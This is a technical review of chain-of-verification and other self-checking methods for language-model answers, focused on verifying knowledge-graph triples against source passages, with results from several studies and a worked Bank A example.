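According to the paper, a model can find its own errors without new information because it often gets facts wrong in a long answer that it can state correctly when asked about them directly. In the Wikidata test, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly when asked about each name separately.

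The two percentages measure different tasks. To write the list, the model has to recall names given a city and a profession. To answer the verification question, it has to recall a birthplace given a name, and text about famous people usually presents the fact in that order. The question therefore gives the model an easier way to recall the same fact. When there is no easier way, there is less reason to expect CoVe to work.

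Newer evidence supports the general idea that models can recognize facts they can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Random guessing would get half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the scores, so the gap is smaller than it looks. In experiments with invented facts, smaller models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and when they were later trained on other material, they kept the ability to verify it longer than the ability to produce it.

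### Open questions and yes/no questions

Step 2 can produce an open question ("Where was Hillary Clinton born?") or a yes/no question ("Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?"). On the Wikipedia category lists, factored checking reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes/no questions, and 0.16 with a fixed template for checking whether each item answered the original question.

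The differences are small, but they are to be expected, because a yes/no question repeats the draft's claim and so puts part of the draft into even a fresh prompt. The joint results fit this explanation. In that version the prompt already contained the whole draft, and both kinds of question scored 0.15.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples from ChatGPT. When asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, it answered Washington, D.C. When asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes and then named a hospital in Washington.

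Models tested in 2026 have a related weakness with facts that change. Davidson and colleagues taught small models an invented fact and then trained them on a new version of it. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but accepted both the old and the new one when asked to verify them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had a similar problem with weekly music charts, where they were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later. Asking a model a yes/no question from memory is therefore a poor way to find an error in a claim's date.

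In the 2026 results, GPT-5.4 was more accurate at judging a proposed basketball score than at recalling it, so open questions aren't always better. An open question works best when it asks about the fact in a way that is easier for the model to answer. If it only repeats the original question, the model may do better judging a candidate answer.

### What the 2023 tests leave open

The tests used one 2023 model, so the gains may not carry over to much stronger ones. When a model makes fewer errors in its draft, the check has fewer errors to fix and more correct claims that it could wrongly change.

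The model also had no text to check its answers against. If it has learned the false claim that Bloomberg was born in New York, it can repeat the claim in both the draft and the verification answer, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Separate prompts stop the draft from influencing the answer, but both still depend on the same training. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's knowledge limits how much the method can help. They suggest adding retrieval to step 3 but didn't test it.

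The original tests of chain-of-verification (CoVe) covered only directly stated factual errors, not errors of reasoning or opinion. None covered lost qualifiers, which CoVe would probably miss because the model bases its questions on what the draft contains.

### Criticism of self-correction

CoVe appeared when many other methods also had models criticize and improve their own output. But *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) soon found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried.

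A year later, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on self-correction and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes it work in general tasks. Several well-known successes depended on unfair experiments. One method decided what needed fixing by comparing the model's answers with the reference answers, which are unavailable in real use. Another started from poor prompts, some with wrong labels in their examples, so almost any second attempt would look like an improvement.

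Kamoi and colleagues treat CoVe as an exception because it suits tasks like listing politicians, where the answer splits into separate names and checking one name is much easier than writing the list. They add that many real tasks don't have this property. A set of triples also splits into separate items, but each item may not be easy to check.

The review also recommends comparing self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as sampling several answers and taking the majority. The CoVe paper doesn't include that comparison. Its gains are over a single draft, so a simpler method might achieve some of them.

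*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how revising answers can lower accuracy. The study tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks, showing each model its earlier answer and instructing it to reconsider. It did not test CoVe, because it used no separate verification questions. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes/no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations).

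The net effect depends on how good the first answers were:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Here A is the share of first answers that are right, R is the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and H is the share of right answers that it breaks. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones. Because 89% of its first answers were right, it fixed 122 answers and broke 159. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 87%.

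The Wikidata lists suited CoVe much better than mostly correct lists would, because five out of six names in Llama 65B's drafts were wrong. If CoVe removed the same proportions of correct and wrong items as in the two-step test from a ten-item list with nine correct items, it would discard about three correct items and still miss the wrong one nearly a quarter of the time.

The wording of the instruction also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, a neutral one the least. When forcefully instructed to change their answers, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. A CoVe prompt that tells the model to look for mistakes could plausibly have the same effect.

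### Tests on newer models

The clearest test of CoVe on recent models found almost no gain. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on all four steps, with each verification question answered independently and no outside tools. The models had to give molecular formulas, formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups (which describe a crystal's symmetry). The table shows the share of stated answers that were wrong, averaged over the four models.

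| Task | No check | CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |

(The CoVe figure for formation energy allows for a minus sign that the grading program misread.)

Polat and colleagues then tried a different check. A program compared each stated value with a chemical database, and if the two disagreed, it gave the model the database value and prompted it to correct its answer. Errors fell from 22% to 4% for molecular formulas and from 31% to 24% for formation energies. The model fixed 80 to 97% of the errors the program flagged, so most of the remaining errors were ones the program had missed.

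In one experiment, the researchers also flagged formation energies that varied between repeated samples, without supplying the right values. This caught about 95% of the errors, but it also flagged many correct answers, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after another attempt. The overall error rate didn't improve.

The contrast with the 2023 results is probably due to the kind of question. A model that can't list New York politicians may still answer correctly when asked where Clinton was born. For the formula of a recently developed drug, the obvious verification question is the original question again, and a model that never learned the formula will fail both times. Error rates were indeed higher for obscure compounds, ranging from 0% for the best-known ones to 58% for the most recent. A model can also make a list more precise by deleting a doubtful name, whereas a question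 with a single answer requires it to find the right one or decline to answer.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, aimed to teach a model when to decline. Their method, VeriFY, trains the model to go through a similar routine by itself. The model answers a question, writes and answers a verification question, then answers the original question again. It declines if its two answers to the original question disagree. The training examples inevitably include false answers, so the researchers excluded those passages from what the model learns to imitate. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Gemma 2 9B answered 77.0% of the questions correctly and 22.0% wrongly before the training. Afterwards it answered 74.3% correctly and 9.7% wrongly, and declined the rest.

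This study does include the comparison that Kamoi and colleagues asked for. With Gemma 2 9B, sampling several answers and declining to answer when they disagreed gave 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong, nearly as good as VeriFY. With the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, sampling gave only 14.8% right answers, compared with 50.0% for VeriFY. The models were all small (up to 12 billion parameters) and from 2024 or 2025, so the results are better evidence that the routine works than that it would help a current system.

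Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, also ran CoVe on newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, but they measured creativity in programming and storytelling. CoVe made most models' output somewhat more varied but had little effect on the share of programs that were correct and obeyed all the constraints.

### Adding retrieval

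A weakness of CoVe is that the model can check its answers only against its own memory. *Retrieving, Rethinking and Revising* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with CoV-RAG, a version that uses retrieved documents. The model answers from five retrieved passages, then scores both the passages and its answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it rewrites the search query, retrieves new passages and answers again. With Llama 2 13B, average accuracy on four sets of questions was 75.1%, compared with 73.8% for an ordinary retrieval system built on the same model. The gain was larger with Vicuna 13B, from 71.1% to 74.8%.

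Despite its name, CoV-RAG leaves out the best-supported part of CoVe. The model judges its answer with the answer in view, and it doesn't write or answer separate verification questions. It was also specially trained on examples labelled by GPT-4. That training improved accuracy even without a second search, so the whole gain can't be due to the verification step.

*RAC* (2024) is closer to what is needed to check triples. It splits an answer into single facts, compares each with retrieved documents, and labels it true, false or not mentioned. It then corrects only the false ones, because rewriting facts that were already right had introduced new errors. The "not mentioned" label matters for hallucinated relations. The source text about Bank A doesn't contradict a head office in Region X, so that triple would be labelled "not mentioned", and a system that corrects only false facts would leave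 it in.

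## Applying chain-of-verification to extracted relations

Each extracted triple comes from a passage the model can reread, whereas a list of politicians has to be checked from memory. The model can therefore verify its draft by checking whether the text supports each triple, rather than whether the fact is true.

### What changes when there is a source text

When the model answers from the passage, "not stated" counts as evidence against a triple. If the passage doesn't mention where Bank A has its head office, (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) fails the test. A model that can't recall the location from memory may never have learned it, so that failure isn't evidence against the triple.

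Including the passage in the prompt also helps with facts the model never learned, such as the formulas of obscure compounds in Polat and colleagues' chemistry tests, because the model only has to find them in the passage.

However, the model's memory can now cause errors. If the verification question is where Marie Curie was born, the model may answer "Warsaw" from memory and approve the triple from the earlier example, although the museum passage doesn't mention her birth. The prompt should therefore require a quotation from the passage with each answer, and an answer should count only if the quotation states it.

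Even with the draft hidden, the model may also repeat its own reading errors. If a sentence's grammar led it to swap cause and effect during extraction, it may do the same when it answers the verification question. The answer will then match the wrong triple, and the triple will pass.

### The procedure

CoVe has no standard version for triples. Its steps could be adapted like this:

1. Attach each triple to the passage it came from.
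2. Write an open question about the relation, and another about possible limits on it.
3. Answer each question from the passage, in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the triple. Allow "not stated" as an answer.
4. Compare the answers with the triple.
5. Keep, repair or drop the triple.
6. Look for facts that the extractor missed, and send any new triples through steps 1 to 5.

Step 1 is easy if the extractor outputs a sentence number or quotation with each triple. Otherwise a program has to search for the evidence. *LEC-KG* (2026), a system that builds graphs about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, searches for sentences that mention both entities. If it finds too few, it accepts sentences that mention only one, and ranks them higher when the entity's name is close to words that suggest the relation.

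The attached text should include some context, because a condition may be in the sentence before or after. Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, used the target sentence, the sentence before it and the paper's title. They found that longer passages recovered a little more data but made extraction less precise.

In step 2, the relation question should name the two entities and leave out the relation. An extractor usually takes both names from the passage, so the likely error is in the relation between them. The original CoVe questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", include the relation and leave out the place, which makes sense when the place is the likely error.

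The question about limits should be the same for every triple, because if a model generated its own questions from (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) alone, nothing in that triple would prompt a question about volatility.

The comparison in step 4 can have four results:

| Result of the comparison | Decision |
|---|---|
| The answers imply the triple as written | Keep |
| The relation is right, but a missing limit changes the meaning | Repair by adding the limit |
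| The passage states the same link differently, for example in the other direction | Repair the relation |
| The passage doesn't state the link | Drop |

A missing qualifier is no reason to reject a triple if the triple means the same thing without it, as with the year in the *Inception* example. Adding the qualifier still takes little effort and may help with the next question.

### Checking the two Bank A triples

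Suppose a user asks whether Bank A may make a high-leverage trade in Region X on a day when volatility is 3%. The extractor has returned (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) and (Bank A, permitted in, Region X), both from the rule that Bank A may execute high-leverage trades in Region X provided daily volatility stays below 2.0%.

Because the two triples connect the same names and the questions hide the relation, one pair of questions covers both. These are the questions and the answers that a competent model might give:

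| Verification question | Answer from the passage |
|---|---|
| What, if anything, does the passage state about how Bank A and Region X are connected? | Bank A may execute high-leverage trades in Region X. |
| What conditions, dates, exceptions or other limits, if any, apply to what the passage states about Bank A and Region X? | Daily volatility has to stay below 2.0%. |

The model then compares each triple with both answers:

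| Extracted triple | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) | The passage describes a permission to trade. Nothing in it implies a head office. | Drop |
| (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) | There is a permission, but the triple omits the volatility condition and the kind of trade. | Repair |

The repaired record is (Bank A, may execute high-leverage trades in, Region X)[condition: daily volatility below 2.0%]. The repair can introduce new errors, such as a limit of 3.0% instead of 2.0%, so the system should check the repaired record against the quotation. TriQua's format suits this check because Liu and colleagues use it to have a model judge a triple and its qualifiers together.

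In step 6, the model is given the user's question, the passage and the one remaining triple, and looks for other facts that the answer needs. There are none here, so the answering model can reply that the trade isn't allowed under this rule, since 3% is above the limit. If the system had dropped the permission triple instead of repairing it, this step would have been the last chance to recover the rule.

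A separate question could also have checked the headquarters triple: "Where is Bank A's head office?" The right answer is "not stated", but the question implies that the bank has a head office and the passage contains only one place name, so a model might well answer "Region X".

### Yes/no questions and relation-only checks

A yes/no question defeats the purpose of hiding the draft because it repeats the draft's claim. For example, "Does the passage state that Bank A has its head office in Region X?" contains the entire triple. A careful model that can see the passage should still answer no. It is more likely to go wrong on "Does the passage state that Bank A is permitted in Region X?", because the natural answer is yes, which leaves out the volatility condition.

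An open question about the relation can also miss the condition. If the model answers that Bank A may trade in Region X, the answer matches the permission triple, and a system that stopped there would keep the triple unchanged. The question about limits is therefore a separate step.

There is good evidence, though, that yes/no questions help catch unsupported facts. Polak and Morgan's method, ChatExtract, extracts triplets of material, value and unit from research papers. When a sentence contains several values, the model first puts them in a table, then answers yes/no questions about whether each entry is in the text. The questions are worded to suggest that the table may contain mistakes, every prompt repeats the passage, and a single "no" is enough to reject the data.

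The ChatExtract test on bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression, used 100 sentences with bulk modulus data and 1,912 sentences with other numbers. GPT-4's overall precision was 90.8% with the follow-up questions and 42.7% without them. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 70.1% and 26.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from passages with no bulk modulus data, where the questions stopped the model from reporting bulk modulus values anyway. In passages that did contain the data, precision was only slightly lower without the questions.

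A yes/no question with a hint of doubt might work well for catching the headquarters triple, since the task is similar. The test can't show whether such questions catch lost conditions, because a set of material, value and unit has no place for the measurement temperature, and none of the questions was about missing limits.

Polak and Morgan also found that recall fell by 10.7 points, to 54.7%, when they started a new conversation for each question with GPT-3.5, while precision hardly changed. They think repeated expressions of doubt led the model to reject too many correct values when it couldn't see that the questions belonged together. Factored checking could lose recall in the same way, although CoVe's open questions don't hint at a mistake. The procedure above should also keep false rejections down, because only the relation question can cause a triple to be dropped, while the limits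 question leads at most to a repair.

None of these studies compared open and yes/no questions on the same extracted triples with the passage available. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the two question types, but their model answered from memory. When the source passage is available, the best argument for open questions is that the answer can include a condition the triple lacks.

A fill-in-the-blank prompt can replace a verification question. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) describes three ways of testing a triple from a model's output by hiding or changing part of it. The model answers a question built around the subject, fills in a masked relation, or picks the true triple from several with different objects. The masked-relation test is the closest to the question about Bank A and Region X, because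 a second prompt compares the new relation with the original.

In *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025), the system writes a chain of triples for the question at query time and marks the parts that are empty or uncertain. The model then fills these in using only exact words from the retrieved documents. This makes it harder for the model to invent details, but it depends on the system marking the right parts as uncertain, and the triples have no slot for a condition.

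*LEC-KG* shows the model the doubtful triple and the evidence sentences, and the model returns either a corrected triple or "reject". The model also considers relations suggested by a second program, which predicts likely links from the rest of the graph, and can accept one that has only implicit support. Accepting such relations may help to complete a graph, but in a check for faithfulness it could reintroduce a familiar guess.

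### Tests on facts extracted from text

The closest direct test comes from chemistry. In *Agent-based Learning of Materials Datasets from Scientific Literature*, Ansari and Moosavi (2023) built a GPT-4 agent called Eunomia and gave it a verification tool based on CoVe. The agent answers each verification question independently, as in factored checking, but users specify the questions in advance.

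In one task, the agent read 77 sentences about doping, which means adding small amounts of an impurity to a material. It had to extract each host material and its dopants.

| Measure | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, hosts | 75.3% | 96.4% |
| Recall, hosts | 76.8% | 85.3% |
| Precision, dopants | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| Recall, dopants | 78.8% | 88.2% |

These gains are large, and the rise in recall is surprising because a check that only removes items can't raise it. The agent may have found some of the missing items when it reread the sentences. With verification, the agent also had a higher F1 than a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 413 labelled sentences. But the test set is small, and the scores count matching words separately for hosts and dopants, so they may not reflect whether the agent linked a dopant to the wrong host.

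The second test of the tool used 101 whole research papers covering 371 metal–organic frameworks (porous crystalline materials). The agent had to label each material as stable in water, unstable, or "not provided", and quote a sentence as its reason. The verification tool checked the reason against written criteria, such as whether the material stays crystalline in water. In one example, the agent had called a material water-stable because of a sentence about heat, and the tool corrected the label. Accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, and the share of materials found rose from 82.7% to 86.2%.

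Ansari and Moosavi didn't use the tool in another task, linking these materials to the molecules they hold, because a suitable check was too complex to define. A question-answering system would often have this problem, because nobody can write criteria in advance for every relation users might ask about. That is a reason to have the model write the relation question, or to use a general question like the one about Bank A. The agent also sometimes skipped the verification tool for no known reason. Having a program run the check on every triple would avoid this.

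Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, tested a related method on medical text. It doesn't use verification questions, but it covers much of the same ground in four steps, all with the same model:

1. The model extracts a list, such as the diagnoses in a clinical note.
2. In the omission step, it looks for items it missed.
3. In the evidence step, it finds a quotation for every item.
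4. In the prune step, it uses the quotations to remove wrong items.

In their illustration, the model first finds only hypertension. The omission step adds a mass on the right adrenal gland and liver fibrosis. The quotation for liver fibrosis shows that the doctors had ruled it out, so the model removes it. The model catches this lost negation by reading the words around the condition's name.

The method improved F1 for all three models tested and on every task in the main results table. The average gain in that table was about 0.035, and more than half of the total gain came from one task, listing the treatment groups in clinical trials. GPT-4's score on that task rose from 0.419 to 0.530. When Gero and colleagues put all the steps into one long prompt, the model did slightly worse than with a simple extraction prompt, so using separate calls for the steps seems to matter.

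The most relevant task for lost qualifiers is medication status, where the model labels each drug in a note as active, discontinued or neither. A record that a patient takes aspirin is wrong if the note says the patient has stopped taking it. The paper mentions a gain of more than 0.3 in F1 for GPT-4 on this task, though its main table covers only drug names. If the figure is right, it suggests that checking can help a great deal when the output has a field for the qualifier, but it doesn't show that the check would add a missing field.

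For the trial groups, 93% of GPT-4's quotations overlapped with text that human annotators had marked as relevant, which makes the output easier for a person to audit. But a quotation can overlap with the relevant text and still omit a qualifier. A person who reads only half of the Bank A rule, for example, could miss the volatility condition.

### Searching for missed facts

Gero and colleagues also measured the omission and prune steps separately. This table shows their results for drug names with GPT-3.5 and for ICD-10 codes (standard codes for diagnoses and procedures) with GPT-4.

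| Version | Drug names: precision | Drug names: recall | ICD-10: precision | ICD-10: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 92.9% | 92.8% | 54.4% | 44.8% |
| With omission step | 88.1% | 94.6% | 55.3% | 50.1% |
| With prune step | 94.9% | 91.6% | 55.7% | 45.1% |
| All steps | 94.2% | 92.8% | 55.8% | 49.8% |

For drug names, the omission step found more correct items but added so many wrong ones that F1 fell. Pruning then removed most of the wrong items but also the extra correct ones, so recall returned to its original level. For ICD-10 codes, the omission step raised recall by five points without lowering precision, and nearly all of that gain remained after pruning.

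The length of the text probably explains much of the difference. The drug notes averaged 382 characters, while the hospital summaries used for the ICD-10 codes averaged 1,400 words. A model is more likely to overlook something in a long document. The researchers repeated the omission step at least five times for long inputs. Query-time extraction usually works with a few short passages, so one search for missed facts may be enough.

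Triples that the search adds need the same check as the rest. In the clinical illustration, the omission step introduced liver fibrosis. Asking what is missing also implies that something is missing, much as asking for a minimum number of items implies that there are that many. Requests for a minimum led to padding in Barali and Paudel's tests. The prompt should allow "nothing" as an answer and limit the search to facts that the user's question needs.

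Other systems search for missed facts differently. *SAFE*, the 2026 framework for multi-step reasoning, runs up to two more rounds of extraction when it prepares its training data. *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* has the model add triples when the chain for a question is incomplete, which is closer to what a query-time system needs.

### Chain-of-verification for graphs written from memory

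*Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models* (Parović, Li and Du, 2025) reports a larger test of CoVe on triples, but without a source text. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote graphs about books and landmarks from memory. Each model started with well-known examples, filled in details such as a book's publisher and genre, and then listed more items, such as other books by the same author. These lists contained the most errors, so the researchers applied CoVe to them, with factored checking and one or two questions for each new title.

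To measure accuracy, they compared the graphs with Wikidata. The percentages below cover only relations whose book or landmark has a Wikidata entry.

| Graph | Relations without CoVe | Relations with CoVe | Match with Wikidata, without CoVe | Match with Wikidata, with CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Llama | 126,224 | 58,796 | 52.2% | 59.2% |
| Books, Qwen | 242,489 | 80,274 | 39.4% | 50.0% |
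| Landmarks, Llama | 122,591 | 53,254 | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks, Qwen | 254,553 | 153,472 | 45.3% | 49.8% |

CoVe raised the match in all four graphs by 4.5 to 10.6 points but made the graphs much smaller. With Llama, 54% of the books in the CoVe graph were in Wikidata, against 41% without CoVe. If relations are spread evenly over the books, about 19,000 relations in the CoVe graph match Wikidata, compared with about 27,000 in the graph without it. So CoVe lost many correct relations as well as wrong ones. The lost correct relations weren't all false rejections, because removing a title also stops the model from using it to find more books.

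Counting only matches with Wikidata understates accuracy. Parović and colleagues examined 180 book relations that didn't match, 30 of each type, and only 77 were wrong. Another 65 were right but worded differently, and 38 were right but missing from Wikidata. CoVe was also slow. With Llama, generating a list took about 2.5 seconds and checking it took about 40.

This is evidence that CoVe can improve a set of triples, but the model checked for truth, using only its memory. It checked only the lists of new titles, not the publishers, genres and other details that it filled in afterwards. The results provide little evidence of how well the same questions would catch an unfaithful triple when the model has the passage.

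### A source check that keeps "partial" triples

A check can find that a triple is incomplete and still accept it. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGG, a system in which several language-model agents build a graph. One agent extracts triples, another attaches quotations, and a verification agent compares the triples with the source and labels each one verified, partial, rejected or hallucinated. Triples that pass go to language-model reviewers, each responsible for part of the graph.

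The verification prompt instructs the model to accept reasonable inferences and states that "partial support counts as valid with lower confidence". By default, the system keeps partially supported triples if their confidence is at least 0.45, and drops them only if the user turns on a strict mode.

The default is a reasonable way to avoid false rejections, but it is risky when a triple has lost a qualifier. (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) would likely be marked "partial", because the source supports a permission but not an unconditional one. The system would then keep the triple with a lower confidence score. The score doesn't show that a volatility limit is missing, so an answering model given the triple could still answer that the trade is allowed. Strict mode would prevent that answer, but it would also delete the only record of the rule.

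It would be better to use the "partial" label to trigger a repair. MAGG can correct triples before the source check and during the final review. But its triples have no separate fields for qualifiers, so a corrected triple would have to include the condition in its relation or entity names. The quotation stored with the triple may also preserve the condition, but that helps only if the answering model reads the quotation.

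In tests on 100 SciERC abstracts with GPT-5, the source check made almost no difference by itself:

| How triples enter the graph | Triples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2,881 | 6.6% | 27.1% | 0.106 |
| Source check | 2,912 | 6.7% | 27.7% | 0.107 |
| One general reviewer | 1,599 | 10.3% | 23.4% | 0.143 |
| Full MAGG system | 1,077 | 12.9% | 19.9% | 0.156 |

All the scores are low, partly because a triple had to match the reference labels exactly and the labels don't include every fact in the text. Still, a lenient source check removed few triples, while the reviewers removed many, which raised precision but lowered recall somewhat.

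Human judges also assessed 120 triples without knowing how each had entered the graph. The source at least partly supported 85% of those that only the full system had admitted, and 62.5% of those found only in the simpler graph. For 20 triples that the reviewers had revised, the figure was 100%. That is promising for repair, but the figures combine "supported" with "partial", which the judges used for slightly under-specified claims. A triple that had lost its condition could pass both the automatic check and the human one.

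### Where verification is only a proposal

No published study appears to have tested CoVe's full question-and-answer procedure on triples extracted at query time. *SAFE* works at a similar point, checking each reasoning step, written as a triple, against the passages while the system works out its answer. But it uses a separately trained verifier that returns a verdict and advice instead of asking open questions. When the answering models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. This result is a reason to test a self-checking version of CoVe before relying on it, even when the source text is available.

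Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming External Knowledge into Triplets for Enhanced Retrieval in RAG of LLMs*, suggest verification as future work. Their system, Tri-RAG, stores each piece of knowledge as a condition, a proof and a conclusion before any question arrives. They write that self-verification or consistency checks "may help validate triplets against the source text", but they didn't test either. Their quality control checks that the format is complete and the fields are of reasonable length, with an optional filter for low confidence.

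Tri-RAG's condition field could hold the Bank A rule's volatility limit, but it also holds anything else that helps match a question to a fact. In an example about the author of *Harry Potter*, it contains the name of the work and the relation "author", neither of which limits the fact. An extractor could therefore fill the field with "Bank A, Region X", leave out the volatility limit, and still pass a check of format and length. Wang and colleagues also had a language model rate how well the extracted conditions matched the user's question. The conditions scored 4.55 out of 5, but that score doesn't measure whether they are complete. To find a missing limit, the verifier would still have to reread the passage and identify the limits it contains.

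## Other verifiers, and designs that return to the source text

Instead of writing questions, a verifier can score a triple, test it against a sentence, apply rules or search for outside evidence. The errors it catches depend mostly on its input, and several published verifiers don't receive the passage that the triple came from.

### Scoring a triple without its passage

The simplest check to build is a prompt that shows a model a triple and asks how good it is. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, use one in DEG-RAG, a system that cleans an extracted graph before anyone searches it. DEG-RAG first merges duplicate names, such as "LLMs" and "Large Language Models". Then, in a step called triple reflection, a language model gives each triple a score from 0 to 1, and the system drops those below 0.2:

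score = judge(subject, relation, object)

Neither the formula nor the prompt includes the passage. The prompt describes the model as an expert who evaluates whether a triple "belongs to commonsense knowledge", and its criteria include factual correctness, relevance and whether the relation suits the two entities. A model can judge all of these from memory, so the score measures plausibility much more than faithfulness to the passage.

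Two of the rejected triples were probably correct extractions, since the descriptions stored with them read like summaries of legal documents. One recorded that Turtle was a borrower in a financial agreement, and the model gave it 0.1 on the grounds that turtles don't borrow money. The other named Michael Scott as a defendant in a securities lawsuit, and the model rejected it on the grounds that Michael Scott is a character in the television show *The Office*.

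A plausibility score would probably let (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) through, because hallucinated relations tend to be plausible guesses. It may also reject surprising but correct news.

Zheng and colleagues tested DEG-RAG with four GraphRAG systems on four sets of 125 questions. A language model compared answers from the original and cleaned graphs on comprehensiveness, diversity, "empowerment" and overall quality, seeing each pair in both orders. With Qwen3-235B, answers from the cleaned graph won 50% to 58% of the comparisons on overall quality, even though cleaning had removed 40% of the entities and 26% to 62% of the relations. Removing triple reflection made the results worse, but less so than removing the merging step. None of the judge's criteria measures whether an answer is faithful to the documents, so the gain is weak evidence that triple reflection removes unfaithful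 triples.

### Testing whether the passage entails the triple

Adding the passage to the prompt changes the task from judging whether a triple is plausible to judging whether the passage entails it. An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two pieces of text and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a triple, a program turns it into a sentence and runs the model on the passage and that sentence.

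"Bank A has its head office in Region X" should get the label "neither", which corresponds to "not mentioned" in RAC. The system therefore has to drop triples with that label as well as contradictions.

In principle, entailment is also the right test for lost qualifiers. A strict entailment model should reject (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) but accept the *Inception* triple without its year. A lenient model could accept both.

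Even a strict verdict doesn't identify what is missing from a triple. Running the test in reverse, from the triple to the passage, doesn't help much. A short triple almost never implies a whole passage, so the test would flag nearly everything. Asking a separate question about limits, as in question-based checking, gives the system an answer it can use to repair the triple.

Liu and colleagues suggest running the checks in A2RAG with either an NLI model or a prompted language model. None of the verifier studies discussed here measured an NLI model by itself on extracted triples, so its advantages remain largely theoretical.

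### Rules learned from past errors

Ming, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR-RE*, built a verifier from an extractor's own mistakes on biomedical text. They prepare it once for each dataset and model:

1. The extractor labels training sentences in which people have already marked the correct relations.
2. For each relation, a program collects the unrelated pairs that the extractor wrongly gave that label.
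3. A language model sorts these mistakes into types and writes yes/no checks to catch them. The checks must not reject any of the correct examples it has been shown.
4. The model revises the checks on new batches of mistakes for up to six rounds, and the researchers keep the version that works best on separate validation data.

In one example, a sentence reports that researchers have investigated detecting circulating DNA as a way to identify cancers. The extractor labelled DNA and cancer as "associated with" each other. A learned check catches this type of mistake, in which two unrelated entities appear in a sentence with a verb that sounds like a relation.

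The verifier reads the sentence, the proposed relation, its definition and the checks for that relation. Its prompt allows a rejection only if the sentence contains no strong supporting phrase and at least one check clearly applies. In borderline cases it accepts the relation, which should limit false rejections.

Ming and colleagues used the verifier on two datasets. In SemRepGS, which has 22 biomedical relations, 68% of the test pairs are unrelated. This table isolates the verifier's effect by keeping each extractor's output fixed:

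| Extractor | Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 54.1% | 85.3% | 66.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 57.6% | 81.6% | 67.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 74.3% | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 46.7% | 74.6% | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 71.6% | 60.5 |

The test contains 1,037 related pairs, so these percentages imply that GPT-5-mini removed about 130 wrong relations and about 40 right ones from its own output. Qwen3-32B removed about 170 wrong relations from the same output but also about 115 right ones. F1 fell below the score with no verifier, so a weak verifier can make the results worse even when it has the same rules.

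The gain was larger on DDI, a drug-interaction dataset in which 83% of pairs are unrelated. With GPT-5-mini as both extractor and verifier, the share of pairs labeled correctly rose from 84.1% to 88.1%. An extractor that has to judge more unrelated pairs has more chances to invent relations, so this kind of verifier has more to remove.

ANCHOR-RE's verifier checks only pairs to which the extractor has assigned a relation, whereas DEPTH's final review also looks for missed relations. ANCHOR-RE's verifier can therefore raise precision but not recall, and it can't replace a wrong relation with the right one.

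Ming and colleagues also ran the system on 100 articles published in 2026, after the model's training data ended. One of the researchers checked 500 of the relations that passed the verifier and judged 69% correct. There is no comparable figure for the system without the verifier.

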